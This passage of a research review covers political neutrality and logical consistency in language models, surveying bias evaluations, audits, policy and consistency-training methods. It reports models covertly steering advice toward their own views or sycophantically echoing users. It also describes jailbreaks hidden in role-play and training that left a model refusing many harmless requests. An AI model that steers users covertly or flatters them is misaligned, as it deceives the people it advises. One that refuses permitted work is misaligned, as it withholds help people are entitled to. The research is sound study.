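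*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting avoids contradictions if the raters can stand in a line so that, on every statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of raters, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. Ann, Ben and Cal can't form such a line, because Ann would have to stand in the middle for P and Q but at one end for "P and Q". Contradictions are therefore less likely in disputes that divide people neatly from left to right than in those that mix several considerations.

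Reward training resembles majority voting because it pools many people's choices and fits them one prompt at a time. It comes close to a majority vote on each question when there are only two possible answers, the original model favours neither, and β is small. In practice, the resemblance is looser. Different people usually rate different prompts, so the reward model has to generalise from incomplete sets of judgments, and raters respond to clarity and tone as well as to an answer's stance. A large majority also produces a bigger lead than a narrow one. Reward training can depart from systematicity because the reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on P and Q can affect its scores for "P and Q". It can also depart from completeness, since an assistant can decline to answer or give a qualified reply.

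The theorem therefore proves only that consistent raters don't guarantee a consistent model. It doesn't show that reward training must produce contradictions, or how often pooling causes them in practice. Pooling could explain Moore and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models were generally less consistent than base models, but so could several other factors. A developer could avoid the dilemma by asking raters only about P and Q separately and deriving the answer to "P and Q". The model would then call the speech incitement, although two of the three raters think it was not.

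## Neutrality and even-handedness as aims of training

A developer that wants its model to handle political questions fairly has to decide what fairness means. It can train the model to take no side, to help both sides equally, to report what experts agree on, or to state a view and keep to it. These aims require different answers to the same request, so a model that meets one can fail a test of another.

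### Four aims and one request

Suppose a user writes: "I want the government to ban assault-style rifles. Write a letter to my senator in support, then tell me whether I'm right." An opponent of the ban sends the same request with the sides reversed.

| Aim | The letter | "Am I right?" | What the opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take no side | An outline of both positions instead | No verdict | The same outline |
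| Help both sides equally | A strong letter for the ban | Any reply that has a matching version for the opponent | An equally strong letter against the ban |
| Report expert consensus | A letter limited to claims that the evidence supports | What researchers agree on, and where the evidence is weak | The same findings |
| State a view and keep to it | A letter, perhaps with a note of disagreement | Yes or no, with reasons | The same verdict on the ban |

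Expert consensus would answer little of this user's question. In its review of studies of gun laws, the research organisation RAND rates the evidence on whether such bans affect mass shootings as inconclusive. It finds better evidence that laws on keeping guns away from children reduce firearm suicides among young people. Neither finding determines how much weight a right to own guns should have.

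Some of the aims are compatible. A model can write both letters well and decline to say who is right. But it can't both decline and state a view, and if it reports a consensus that one party rejects, that party will probably consider it biased.

A model that writes equally persuasive letters for both users would get full marks on a test of even-handedness. The same letters would get the lowest possible score on a test of stable belief such as VAL-Bench, because they support opposite claims. Refusing both requests would reverse the result, since only VAL-Bench rewards this.

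### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions, with five political slants for each of 100 topics. A neutral question on immigration asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The emotionally charged conservative version calls immigration an invasion. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

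- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively when the user has not asked for that
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

A model scores well only if it discusses the subject without taking a side, so one that consistently stated the same view would score badly.

The two GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers, which may have helped it. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes responses on non-political topics such as recipes and code. If one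 response in 500 concerned politics, up to 5% of those could show bias and the estimate would still hold.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines bias and that it measures behaviour rather than truth-seeking. OpenAI's list of five faults does work as a definition, but the second objection is sound, because a model could avoid all five while giving equal space to each side's false claims.

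OpenAI sets out its broader policy in its Model Spec. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version told models to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. This counts against a model that steers users towards its own politics.

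According to Newsroom America, the revision also tells models to use past conversations and memories to work out what a user intends and prefers. This may conflict with neutrality, because a model that adapts to each user's preferences may also adapt to their politics. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that ChatGPT's personalisation settings change how it communicates facts but not the facts themselves. An answer can still become more partisan if it emphasises different facts.

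### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that Claude should help people on either side, avoid unsolicited political opinions, stay factually accurate, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would accept, a standard known as the ideological Turing test.

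Anthropic pursues neutrality and even-handedness partly through Claude's system prompt and partly through training that rewards answers for matching written character traits. Under one trait, Claude should offer information or perspectives on subjects such as gun control without taking sides. Under another, Claude does not produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". This fits awkwardly with making the best case for a viewpoint on request, since a letter to a senator, for example, is meant to change the senator's mind. Anthropic calls the process experimental and says it regularly revises the traits.

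To measure even-handedness, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, covering 150 topics. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes, analysis and direct questions about what the model would support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Anthropic separately measured refusals and whether replies acknowledged opposing views.

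| Model | Even-handedness (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 |

The models in this comparison are no longer current, and they weren't all tested under the same conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably affect even-handedness, so GPT-5 might have done better in ChatGPT, where it has a system prompt.

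When GPT-5 regraded a sample, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. The two model graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Graders therefore have to decide whether a pair can count as even-handed when one reply politely avoids the request.

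### xAI and truth-seeking

Elon Musk has said that xAI's Grok should be "maximally truth-seeking". For factual questions, this aim resembles reporting expert consensus, except that the model should depart from it when the evidence supports a different answer. Truth-seeking gives little guidance on how to weigh gun rights against public safety, because people disagree about whether that question has a true answer.

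The computer scientist Moa Johansson says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that Musk has also asked for a model closer to his own political views. Training for those views would serve the truth only where they are correct. The stated aim did not prevent Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test but could still have a political lean, since a model can write well for both sides and favour one when asked for its view.

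### The US executive order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, and sets two requirements:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily find out about them.

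If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these rules, the vendor must pay to remove the model. In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to write both requirements into their contracts, obtain documentation about each model, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. The guidance doesn't require a model to reach a set score on a particular test.

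Critics object that the order itself is not neutral. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) points out that the order's definition of political bias favours the government's position on contentious issues, including DEI. A model that took no side on DEI programmes would describe the case for them as fairly as the case against, and an official could read that as promoting a dogma. Vendors also have a reason to guess what officials want, because they risk having to pay removal costs. Since companies often sell agencies much the same model that the public uses, the effects could spread beyond government.

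Supporters can reply that any customer may specify what it buys, and that the order leaves the private market alone. They also regard some of its targets as plain errors, such as the order's example of an image generator changing the race or sex of historical figures. The exception for judgments that users can find out about is fairly permissive, because vendors can use it by publishing system prompts and specifications.

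Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's evaluation to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Political pressure may explain the evaluation's timing, but Anthropic says it has trained Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024, more than a year before the executive order.

### Four outside audits

Some independent audits have concluded that leading models lean left, others that they stay near the political centre, and others that they lean slightly towards the views of whoever is asking. Much of the disagreement arises because the audits measured different things.

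Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant, as Harrison (2025) reports for Stanford's business school, and more users trusted the answers when the researchers prompted the models to be neutral. Because both parties perceived this slant, Republican hostility alone is unlikely to explain the result. But a correct answer can seem slanted if it supports one party's claim.

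In June 2026 the Washington Post compared six chatbots, including Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab. The chatbots handled political questions very differently, and some had clearer partisan slants than others (Vivek, 2026, *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*). Including a chatbot for a partisan audience naturally gives a wider range of results than testing only the largest companies' products.

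The largest of the audits concerned Sweden's 2026 election. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, using neutral, positive and negative wordings. Six models produced 148,302 texts, which a seventh labelled on a scale from fully supporting the proposal to fully opposing it. With neutral wording, most of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals, while most of Grok's were fully supportive on 50.

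That support may be weak evidence of the models' politics, because the "neutral" wording was not always neutral. The paper's example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a model that complies with such a request will argue in favour of whatever is proposed. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Someone could consistently support both, but most of the parties that want one oppose the other, so the models were probably following the wording. Grok's scores, −0.46 and 1.92, were more conservative and more coherent.

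Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the models' positions with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, with Grok almost equally close to the centre-right Moderates, but none of the differences between parties were statistically significant. Centrism is also hard to interpret on this measure, because each party's position on a proposal is coded as 1 or 2 points for or against it. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 throughout and be closest to the party with the mildest positions.

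Similar tests in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that these results differ from the Swedish ones because Sweden is generally to the left of the United States on issues such as tax and welfare. The same text could therefore seem left-wing to an American and moderate to a Swede, which would reconcile the findings of Bruinsma and colleagues with those of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall.

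The Swedish study sent its prompts through a programming interface, without the chat history that a regular user builds up. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, tested how that history affects the answers. For the study, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races let a browser extension ask election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models scored the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to 3 (favouring Republicans), without being told which ones ChatGPT had personalised.

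With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under 0.1 points on the judges' scale. This is a far smaller effect than Fu and colleagues produced by giving models an explicit political profile. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, as CITP found no substantial difference in tone or sources. The analysis is preliminary, but unlike the other three audits, it was designed to measure whether a model gives Democrats and Republicans slightly different answers, which can happen even when the model is balanced on average.

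### Advising and arguing

Even-handedness tests rely heavily on requests to argue for a side, but people also ask models to help them make up their minds. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of request using 220 contested questions about public policy, morals, etiquette, software and trust in AI. They first made each of six models choose a side. In new conversations, they asked each model to argue for each side, and to help a user who was leaning one way think the question through.

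Two model judges scored each reply from −4 to 4, where a positive score means that the reply supports the side the model chose. If s₁ is the score when the user leans towards that side and s₂ is the score when the user leans the other way, then:

model's influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

user's influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

When asked whether governments should cancel student debt, Grok 4.6 opened every reply with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Both scores in the published example were 4, so the model's influence was 4 and the user's was 0. A model that fully supported each user's side would score 4 and −4, making its own influence 0 and the user's 4.

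When the models were asked to argue for a particular side, the requested side had an average influence of 3.87 and their own choice had almost none. All six would therefore do well on an even-handedness test built from such requests. Their advice on public policy varied much more.

| Model | Model's influence | User's influence | Replies with no verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3 |
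| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer mostly took no side. Grok came closest to stating a view and keeping to it, although its replies also shifted with the user's opinion. The other three mainly supported whatever the user thought, so they treated both sides alike but would give contradictory advice to two users who disagreed. This behavior in GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three, fits poorly with OpenAI's aim of not amplifying a user's slant.

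According to the paper's subtitle, models "covertly steer advice toward their own opinions". On public policy, this describes Grok much better than the other models, whose own choices had little influence on their advice. The effect was more than four times as strong on moral questions.

"Covertly" also needs qualifying. Of the replies that criticised only the user's position, 85% did not state a view as the model's own. But that 85% includes replies such as Grok's flat "No", which most readers would take as Grok's view. Some of Claude Sonnet 5's replies are better examples of covert steering. When two users leaned in opposite directions on whether a small team should keep its code in one repository, Claude offered to "pressure-test" each user's opinion and nudged both towards a single repository. But Claude also stated its own view in 42% of its critical replies, more than any other model.

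Pradhan and colleagues also applied a probe, a simple classifier of a model's internal activity, to the three open-weight models. On public policy, the probe identified Ministral's chosen side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's advice mostly followed the user. Altering that activity reversed the advice of Ministral and Qwen but hardly affected Muse's. All three models could still argue for an assigned side after the change. Training therefore seems to affect both which side a model chooses and how much that choice influences its answers in each kind of conversation.

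These results depend on a forced choice, which may not reflect a settled stance. Muse made a strong choice on 73% of the policy questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 4%, so models with very different tendencies can give similar neutral advice. The study used one English wording for each type of request. Its users always stated a leaning, so it does not show how the models advise someone who is undecided.

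### Whether full neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that political neutrality in AI is impossible but that developers can approximate it. Bruinsma and colleagues cite them in arguing that neutrality has competing and sometimes incompatible meanings, and that removing all political judgment is not feasible and may not be desirable.

Writing about politics requires choices that are themselves political. Someone summarizing the gun debate has to call the subject "gun control", "gun safety" or something else, and even "assault-style rifle" is a disputed term. The writer also has to decide which positions to include. Most would leave out a proposal to confiscate every privately owned gun, and its few supporters could fairly call that a judgment about which views are reasonable. Anthropic asks for neutral terms only "where possible", which implies that they sometimes don't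 exist.

Declining to answer does not avoid the problem. If a model treats a well-established fact as an open question because one party disputes it, the model helps that party. Refusing to write persuasive letters also affects people unequally, since those who can write well or pay someone else to write for them lose less. A model that takes no side on a question can still imply a position on it through its other answers, as in the earlier example about speech and incitement.

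Those who think neutrality is achievable can reply that these arguments set the standard too high. A judge is expected to be neutral between the parties in court, not between all conceivable positions. A model could likewise be neutral on a specific question between the main positions in a particular country. Each side would have to accept the description of its own view and be unable to tell which side the writer favours. ChatGPT's rare voting recommendations and GPT's mostly balanced Swedish texts suggest that training can get fairly close to this standard. But neutrality would then depend on the audience, so a model that serves many countries would need to adjust its answers for each, and those answers might conflict.

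OpenAI reports that even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias. This could mean that perfect neutrality is out of reach, or only that a strict grader will find some fault in any answer. Anthropic found that the more dimensions a test includes, the less likely any model is to pass, which supports the second explanation. However, the developer chooses the dimensions, so a better score shows only that a model is closer to that developer's idea of neutrality.

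Pradhan and colleagues favour disclosure. They argue that if models inevitably pick up positions from human writing, the main problem is that users can't tell when those positions are shaping the advice. A model could disclose which way it leans before helping someone decide, which would let users discount its advice, though they might not do so. Research cited in the paper found that warning people about a sycophantic system changed their opinion of it without reliably reducing its influence.

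## Training a model to be consistent

Ordinary training objectives score one answer at a time, so they can't penalise a contradiction between two conversations. *Position* (2026), which urges developers to optimise models for self-consistency, proposes adding a function that scores how well a model's answers to several questions fit together. The function can encode entailment, factual agreement or any other relation between the answers. Some researchers have put rules of logic into the training objective. Others only train a model to give the same answer when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes.

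### A loss for broken rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, fine-tune a model on a list of facts and logical rules. For each statement in a rule, they ask a question such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and read off the probability that the model answers yes. They treat these probabilities as independent, add up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false that obey the rule, and minimise

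loss = −ln P(the rule holds)

For a statement A and its negation, the rule is that exactly one is true. If the model gives A probability p and not-A probability q, then

P(the rule holds) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and not-A 0.7. The rule then holds with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, and the loss is about 0.97. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.20.

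Coherent probabilities do not always give a low loss. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent, but their loss is 0.65, because the loss reaches zero only when the model is certain that one statement is true and the other is false. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what a model learns. This bias would reward a model for becoming certain about a contested question when it has good reason to be unsure.

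The same formula works for rules about more than two statements. If the model gives each of the three earlier statements about speech and incitement a probability of 0.9, it accepts all three with probability 0.73, and the loss is 1.31. Lowering any one of the probabilities to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.08.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B with simple facts about things such as albatrosses. They trained the model on some facts and rules and tested it on other facts that follow from them. In the table, 1 is a perfect score. The negation column shows how often the model gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and the implication column shows how often it accepted what its own answers implied.

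| Training | Factual accuracy (F1 score) | Negation | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Facts without rules | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Negation rules | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Implication rules | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both kinds of rule | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

A model trained only on implication rules became almost perfect at implication but almost always failed at negation. When trained on both implication and negation rules, the model averaged 0.80 across six measures, compared with 0.55 for Llama 2 70B, which is ten times larger but was not trained on these rules.

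Some of the improvement carried over to new subjects. After training on rules about six broad categories, such as dog and boat, the model's factual score on 432 narrower categories rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and its negation score rose from 0.26 to 0.42. But its score for reasoning backwards from a false conclusion to a false premise fell from 0.84 to 0.59. The rules also help less when there are many labelled facts. With the same few facts, a smaller model scored 0.99 for implication when trained with this method and 0.72 with ordinary fine-tuning, but both methods scored 0.98 when the researchers supplied most of the available facts.

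### Learning "not", "and" and "or" from known facts

*Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of a special loss. The researchers take facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Vietnam, capital, Hanoi". Each prompt contains a claim and the relevant part of the graph, and the model must say whether the claim is correct. The training claims include single facts, false versions of them, and pairs joined by "and" or "or". The researchers prove that a model which correctly judges a compound claim and all its parts is consistent about them, so they train for accuracy and expect consistency to follow.

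Training mostly improved both accuracy and consistency. The researchers trained three models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on one graph and tested them on that graph and two others. Average accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.88, and average consistency from 0.74 to 0.88. On single facts from an unfamiliar graph, Llama 2 7B's consistency rose from 0.44 to 0.88, but on "or" claims from the same graph it fell from 0.95 to 0.78. The training also helped with longer formulas that the models had not seen, though in one of these tests Llama 2 13B's accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.38 even as its consistency rose from 0.75 to 0.85.

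The researchers test negation by replacing the object of a fact with a wrong one, for example by naming a place in Iran as the capital of Vietnam. A model passes if it accepts one claim and rejects the other, even if it accepts the false one. The test therefore shows whether the model responds differently to the two claims, but not whether it handles the word "not" correctly.

The method needs a correct answer to every training question, so it could teach a model to apply a fixed definition, such as the Montevideo criteria for statehood, but it can't directly teach a stance on whether the state should punish incitement.

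Consistency training that transfers well to new facts may not transfer as well to messier material. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studies models that judge texts against several rules at once. Such a judge can approve a text when given all the rules but find a violation when asked about one rule separately. The researchers first fine-tuned judges on consistent examples, but these were hard to collect because the models contradicted themselves so often, and the judges generalised poorly to new scenarios. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward that compares the judge's overall verdict with the original model's separate verdicts on each rule.

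### Training on a model's own inferences

A model can also supply its own rules. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, use the following procedure:

1. The model writes some seed statements, or the developer provides them.
2. For each seed, the model writes other statements that the seed implies or contradicts.
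3. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a program finds the most probable set of true-or-false labels that respects the implications and contradictions.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

Suppose the model writes the seed statement "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" and gives it a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.2 to "The UK is famous for country music", which it treats as an implication of the seed, and 0.9 to "Country music originated in the United States", which contradicts the seed. Accepting the seed means accepting the implication and rejecting the contradiction, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. The most probable combination that rejects the seed has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The program therefore labels the seed false, even though the model gave it a probability of 0.6.

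Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actor Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. Before training, the model called both claims true in 34.4% of pairs. Afterwards it did so in 12.0% to 19.2%, depending on the version of the method, and its accuracy rose from 63% to 72–73%. But training on the seeds alone, without any implications or contradictions, cut the rate to 20.4%. The published figures also imply that the model called both claims false more often after training, in 28% to 37% of pairs, up from 18%, so it became more consistent partly by rejecting more claims.

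The method also helped models draw conclusions from new facts. After ordinary fine-tuning on sentences like "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", a model could name the child when given the parent in 2.2% of cases, compared with 48.3% after deductive closure training. The gains were much smaller for facts that linked a person to a description, where accuracy on reversed questions reached 11% to 16%. They also shrank as the number of new facts grew. The best version correctly answered 42% of questions about the consequences of ten new facts, but 15% with a thousand.

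The program checks each statement only against its seed. If it rejects the claim that country music began in the UK, it can accept both "Country music originated in the United States" and "Country music originated in Ireland", because it never compares the two.

### Checking answers before giving them

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks a model's answers without changing the model. The model reads some premises and labels a conclusion true, false or unknown. The method then prompts the model to label the conclusion's negation, and accepts the two answers if one is "true" and the other "false". If either is "unknown", it prompts the model to reconsider. If both remain "unknown", it prompts the model for a yes or no on whether the premises entail the conclusion, and likewise for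 the negation. If the model labels both statements true or both false, a further prompt makes it choose between them.

On 204 logic problems, this raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 63.7% to 68.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 42.2% to 49.0%. Both models have since been superseded. The test did not let them write out their reasoning, which probably lowered all four scores. The check needed four to five calls to the model per question. It also made Claude overconfident in some cases, increasing the number of undecidable problems to which it gave a definite answer from 13 to 21.

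Such a check makes answers consistent only within a single run. Asking about the negation in another conversation starts a new run, which may give a different result. Calanzone and colleagues raise this objection to methods that correct a model's answers with an external solver. It is a serious objection for assistants, because their users talk to them in separate conversations. The problems were also written in formal notation, where negation is unambiguous. In English, denying that the state should punish incitement could mean that the state must not punish it, or only that it need not.

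### Ignoring irrelevant parts of a prompt

The methods so far compare answers to different questions. A more modest aim is to keep a model's answer to a single question stable. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind pursued this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then added a misleading cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong option, and fine-tuned the model to give its original answer to the altered prompt. In a second version, they trained the model's internal activity, rather than its text, to match across the two prompts.

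The researchers trained on three collections of questions and tested on a different one, the general-knowledge exam MMLU. Training raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 86.0% to 89.2%. Gemma 3 27B, which had more room to improve, went from 67.8% to 79.5%. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. The training objective mattered, because when the researchers used the same kind of answer pairs for DPO, rewarding the original answer over the misled one, Gemini's resistance fell to 73.0%.

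The method assumes that the model's answer to the plain question is good. Irpan and colleagues warn that it could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, so in their safety experiments they kept only examples where the model had behaved well at first. They also note that a model may learn to ignore too much. After they trained Gemini to refuse harmful requests hidden in role-play and similar disguises, the disguises worked 2.9% of the time on one test, down from 67.8%. But on a test of harmless requests written to look suspicious, the model answered 73.1%, down from 98.1%. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) follows up this work and also treats sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests as failures to ignore a prompt's surface form.

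None of these tests used contested questions, for which a developer would first have to decide which cues are irrelevant. Training a model to copy its answers to plain questions would also preserve any instability in those answers. A model that answers yes to a plain question 60% of the time would learn to answer yes 60% of the time whatever opinion the user states.

Other researchers remove that variation directly. They sample several answers to one question and reward the model when the answers agree, without knowing which is correct. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) extends this to several languages. The reward is the negative entropy of the answers, which is 0 when they all agree and about −0.67 when they split 60 to 40. The reward is the same whether the answers are all yes or all no, so such training could make a model's Chinese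 and English answers about Taiwan match without determining which side they take.

### Political Consistency Training

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies consistency training to politics. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, focus on bias that shows only when someone compares two answers. In their main example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity at length, but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and instead criticised particular doctrines and movements. A user who saw only one of these replies might find it reasonable.

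To measure this, they drew up 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the left and one with the right, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked models to describe each subject as good, bad, right and wrong, using five templates that include "Argue that…" and "Tell me how…". This gives 1,000 pairs of replies. GPT-5.5 scored them in two ways:

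- **Sentiment consistency.** The judge compares the two replies for differences in framing, such as more caveats on one side, and marks the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. It works from a list of 38 techniques.
- **Helpfulness consistency.** The judge marks each reply separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

The second name is misleading because the score is an average and involves no comparison. A model that is fully helpful about every left-wing subject and completely unhelpful about every right-wing one scores 50%, the same as a model that is partly helpful about everything.

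Training uses different prompts and two other judging instructions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Half of the roughly 1,000 prompts ask how good or how bad a left-wing or right-wing position is, and the judge gives each answer a helpfulness score h. The other half are open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Gemini has already written two reference answers, or anchors, while under instructions to act as a covert left-wing or right-wing activist. The judge places the model's answer between the anchors with a slant score b, where 1 matches the left anchor, 3 is the midpoint and 5 matches the right anchor. It also gives a substance score a, which is highest when the answer reaches a real conclusion. The rewards are

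reward = H(h) for questions about how good or bad something is

reward = B(b) × A(a) for open requests

where H, B and A convert the judge's scores as follows.

| Judge's score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (helpfulness) | −4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| B (slant) | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| A (substance) | 0 | 1 | 3 | – | – | – |

A model could score well on balance by hedging, since an answer that commits to nothing leans neither way. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, for example, scored 48.6% for sentiment consistency, higher than any of the newer commercial models in the main comparison, but only 24.4% for helpfulness. Conversely, a model can maximise a reward for helpfulness by enthusiastically agreeing with whatever the prompt proposes. Phan and colleagues therefore train on both. Because they multiply B by A, an empty answer scores zero, however balanced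 it is. An answer with a moderate slant and a real conclusion scores 2 × 3 = 6, while a balanced answer that reaches no real conclusion scores 4 × 1 = 4. An answer needs both balance and a conclusion to get the maximum of 12.

### How the trained model compares

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and compared it with leading models of spring 2026.

| Model | Sentiment consistency (%) | Helpfulness consistency (%) |
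|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1 | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 |

The improvement is large for so little training, although at 61.5% the judge still found some asymmetry in many of the pairs. The lead over commercial models is less certain. One test template, "Tell me how good X is", is also a training template, and another only adds "Don't hold back!" to it. The trained model did best relative to the others on these two. It scored below Grok 4.1 Fast for sentiment consistency when asked to write a paragraph (64.8% against 70.0%) or argue a case (60.5% against 71.0%). The training subjects came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues,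 which probably overlaps with the test subjects.

Tests in other formats are therefore more informative. On Anthropic's even-handedness test, the trained model's score rose from 82% to 98%, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 90%. Phan and colleagues also repeated the forced choices from *Utility Engineering*, which imply how many lives in one group a model would trade for lives in another. The typical gap in the implied value of lives between white people and other racial groups fell from about 38-fold to about threefold. Such ratios depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions, but the training contained no questions of this kind. In choices between American policies, the model moved toward the centre but remained on the left, going from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at 9.7.

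A system prompt had a different effect. Adding Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%. Helpfulness fell partly because the instructions tell Claude to end a persuasive piece with opposing views, and the helpfulness judge deducts points for discussing such views at length.

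### Counterparts, midpoints and judges

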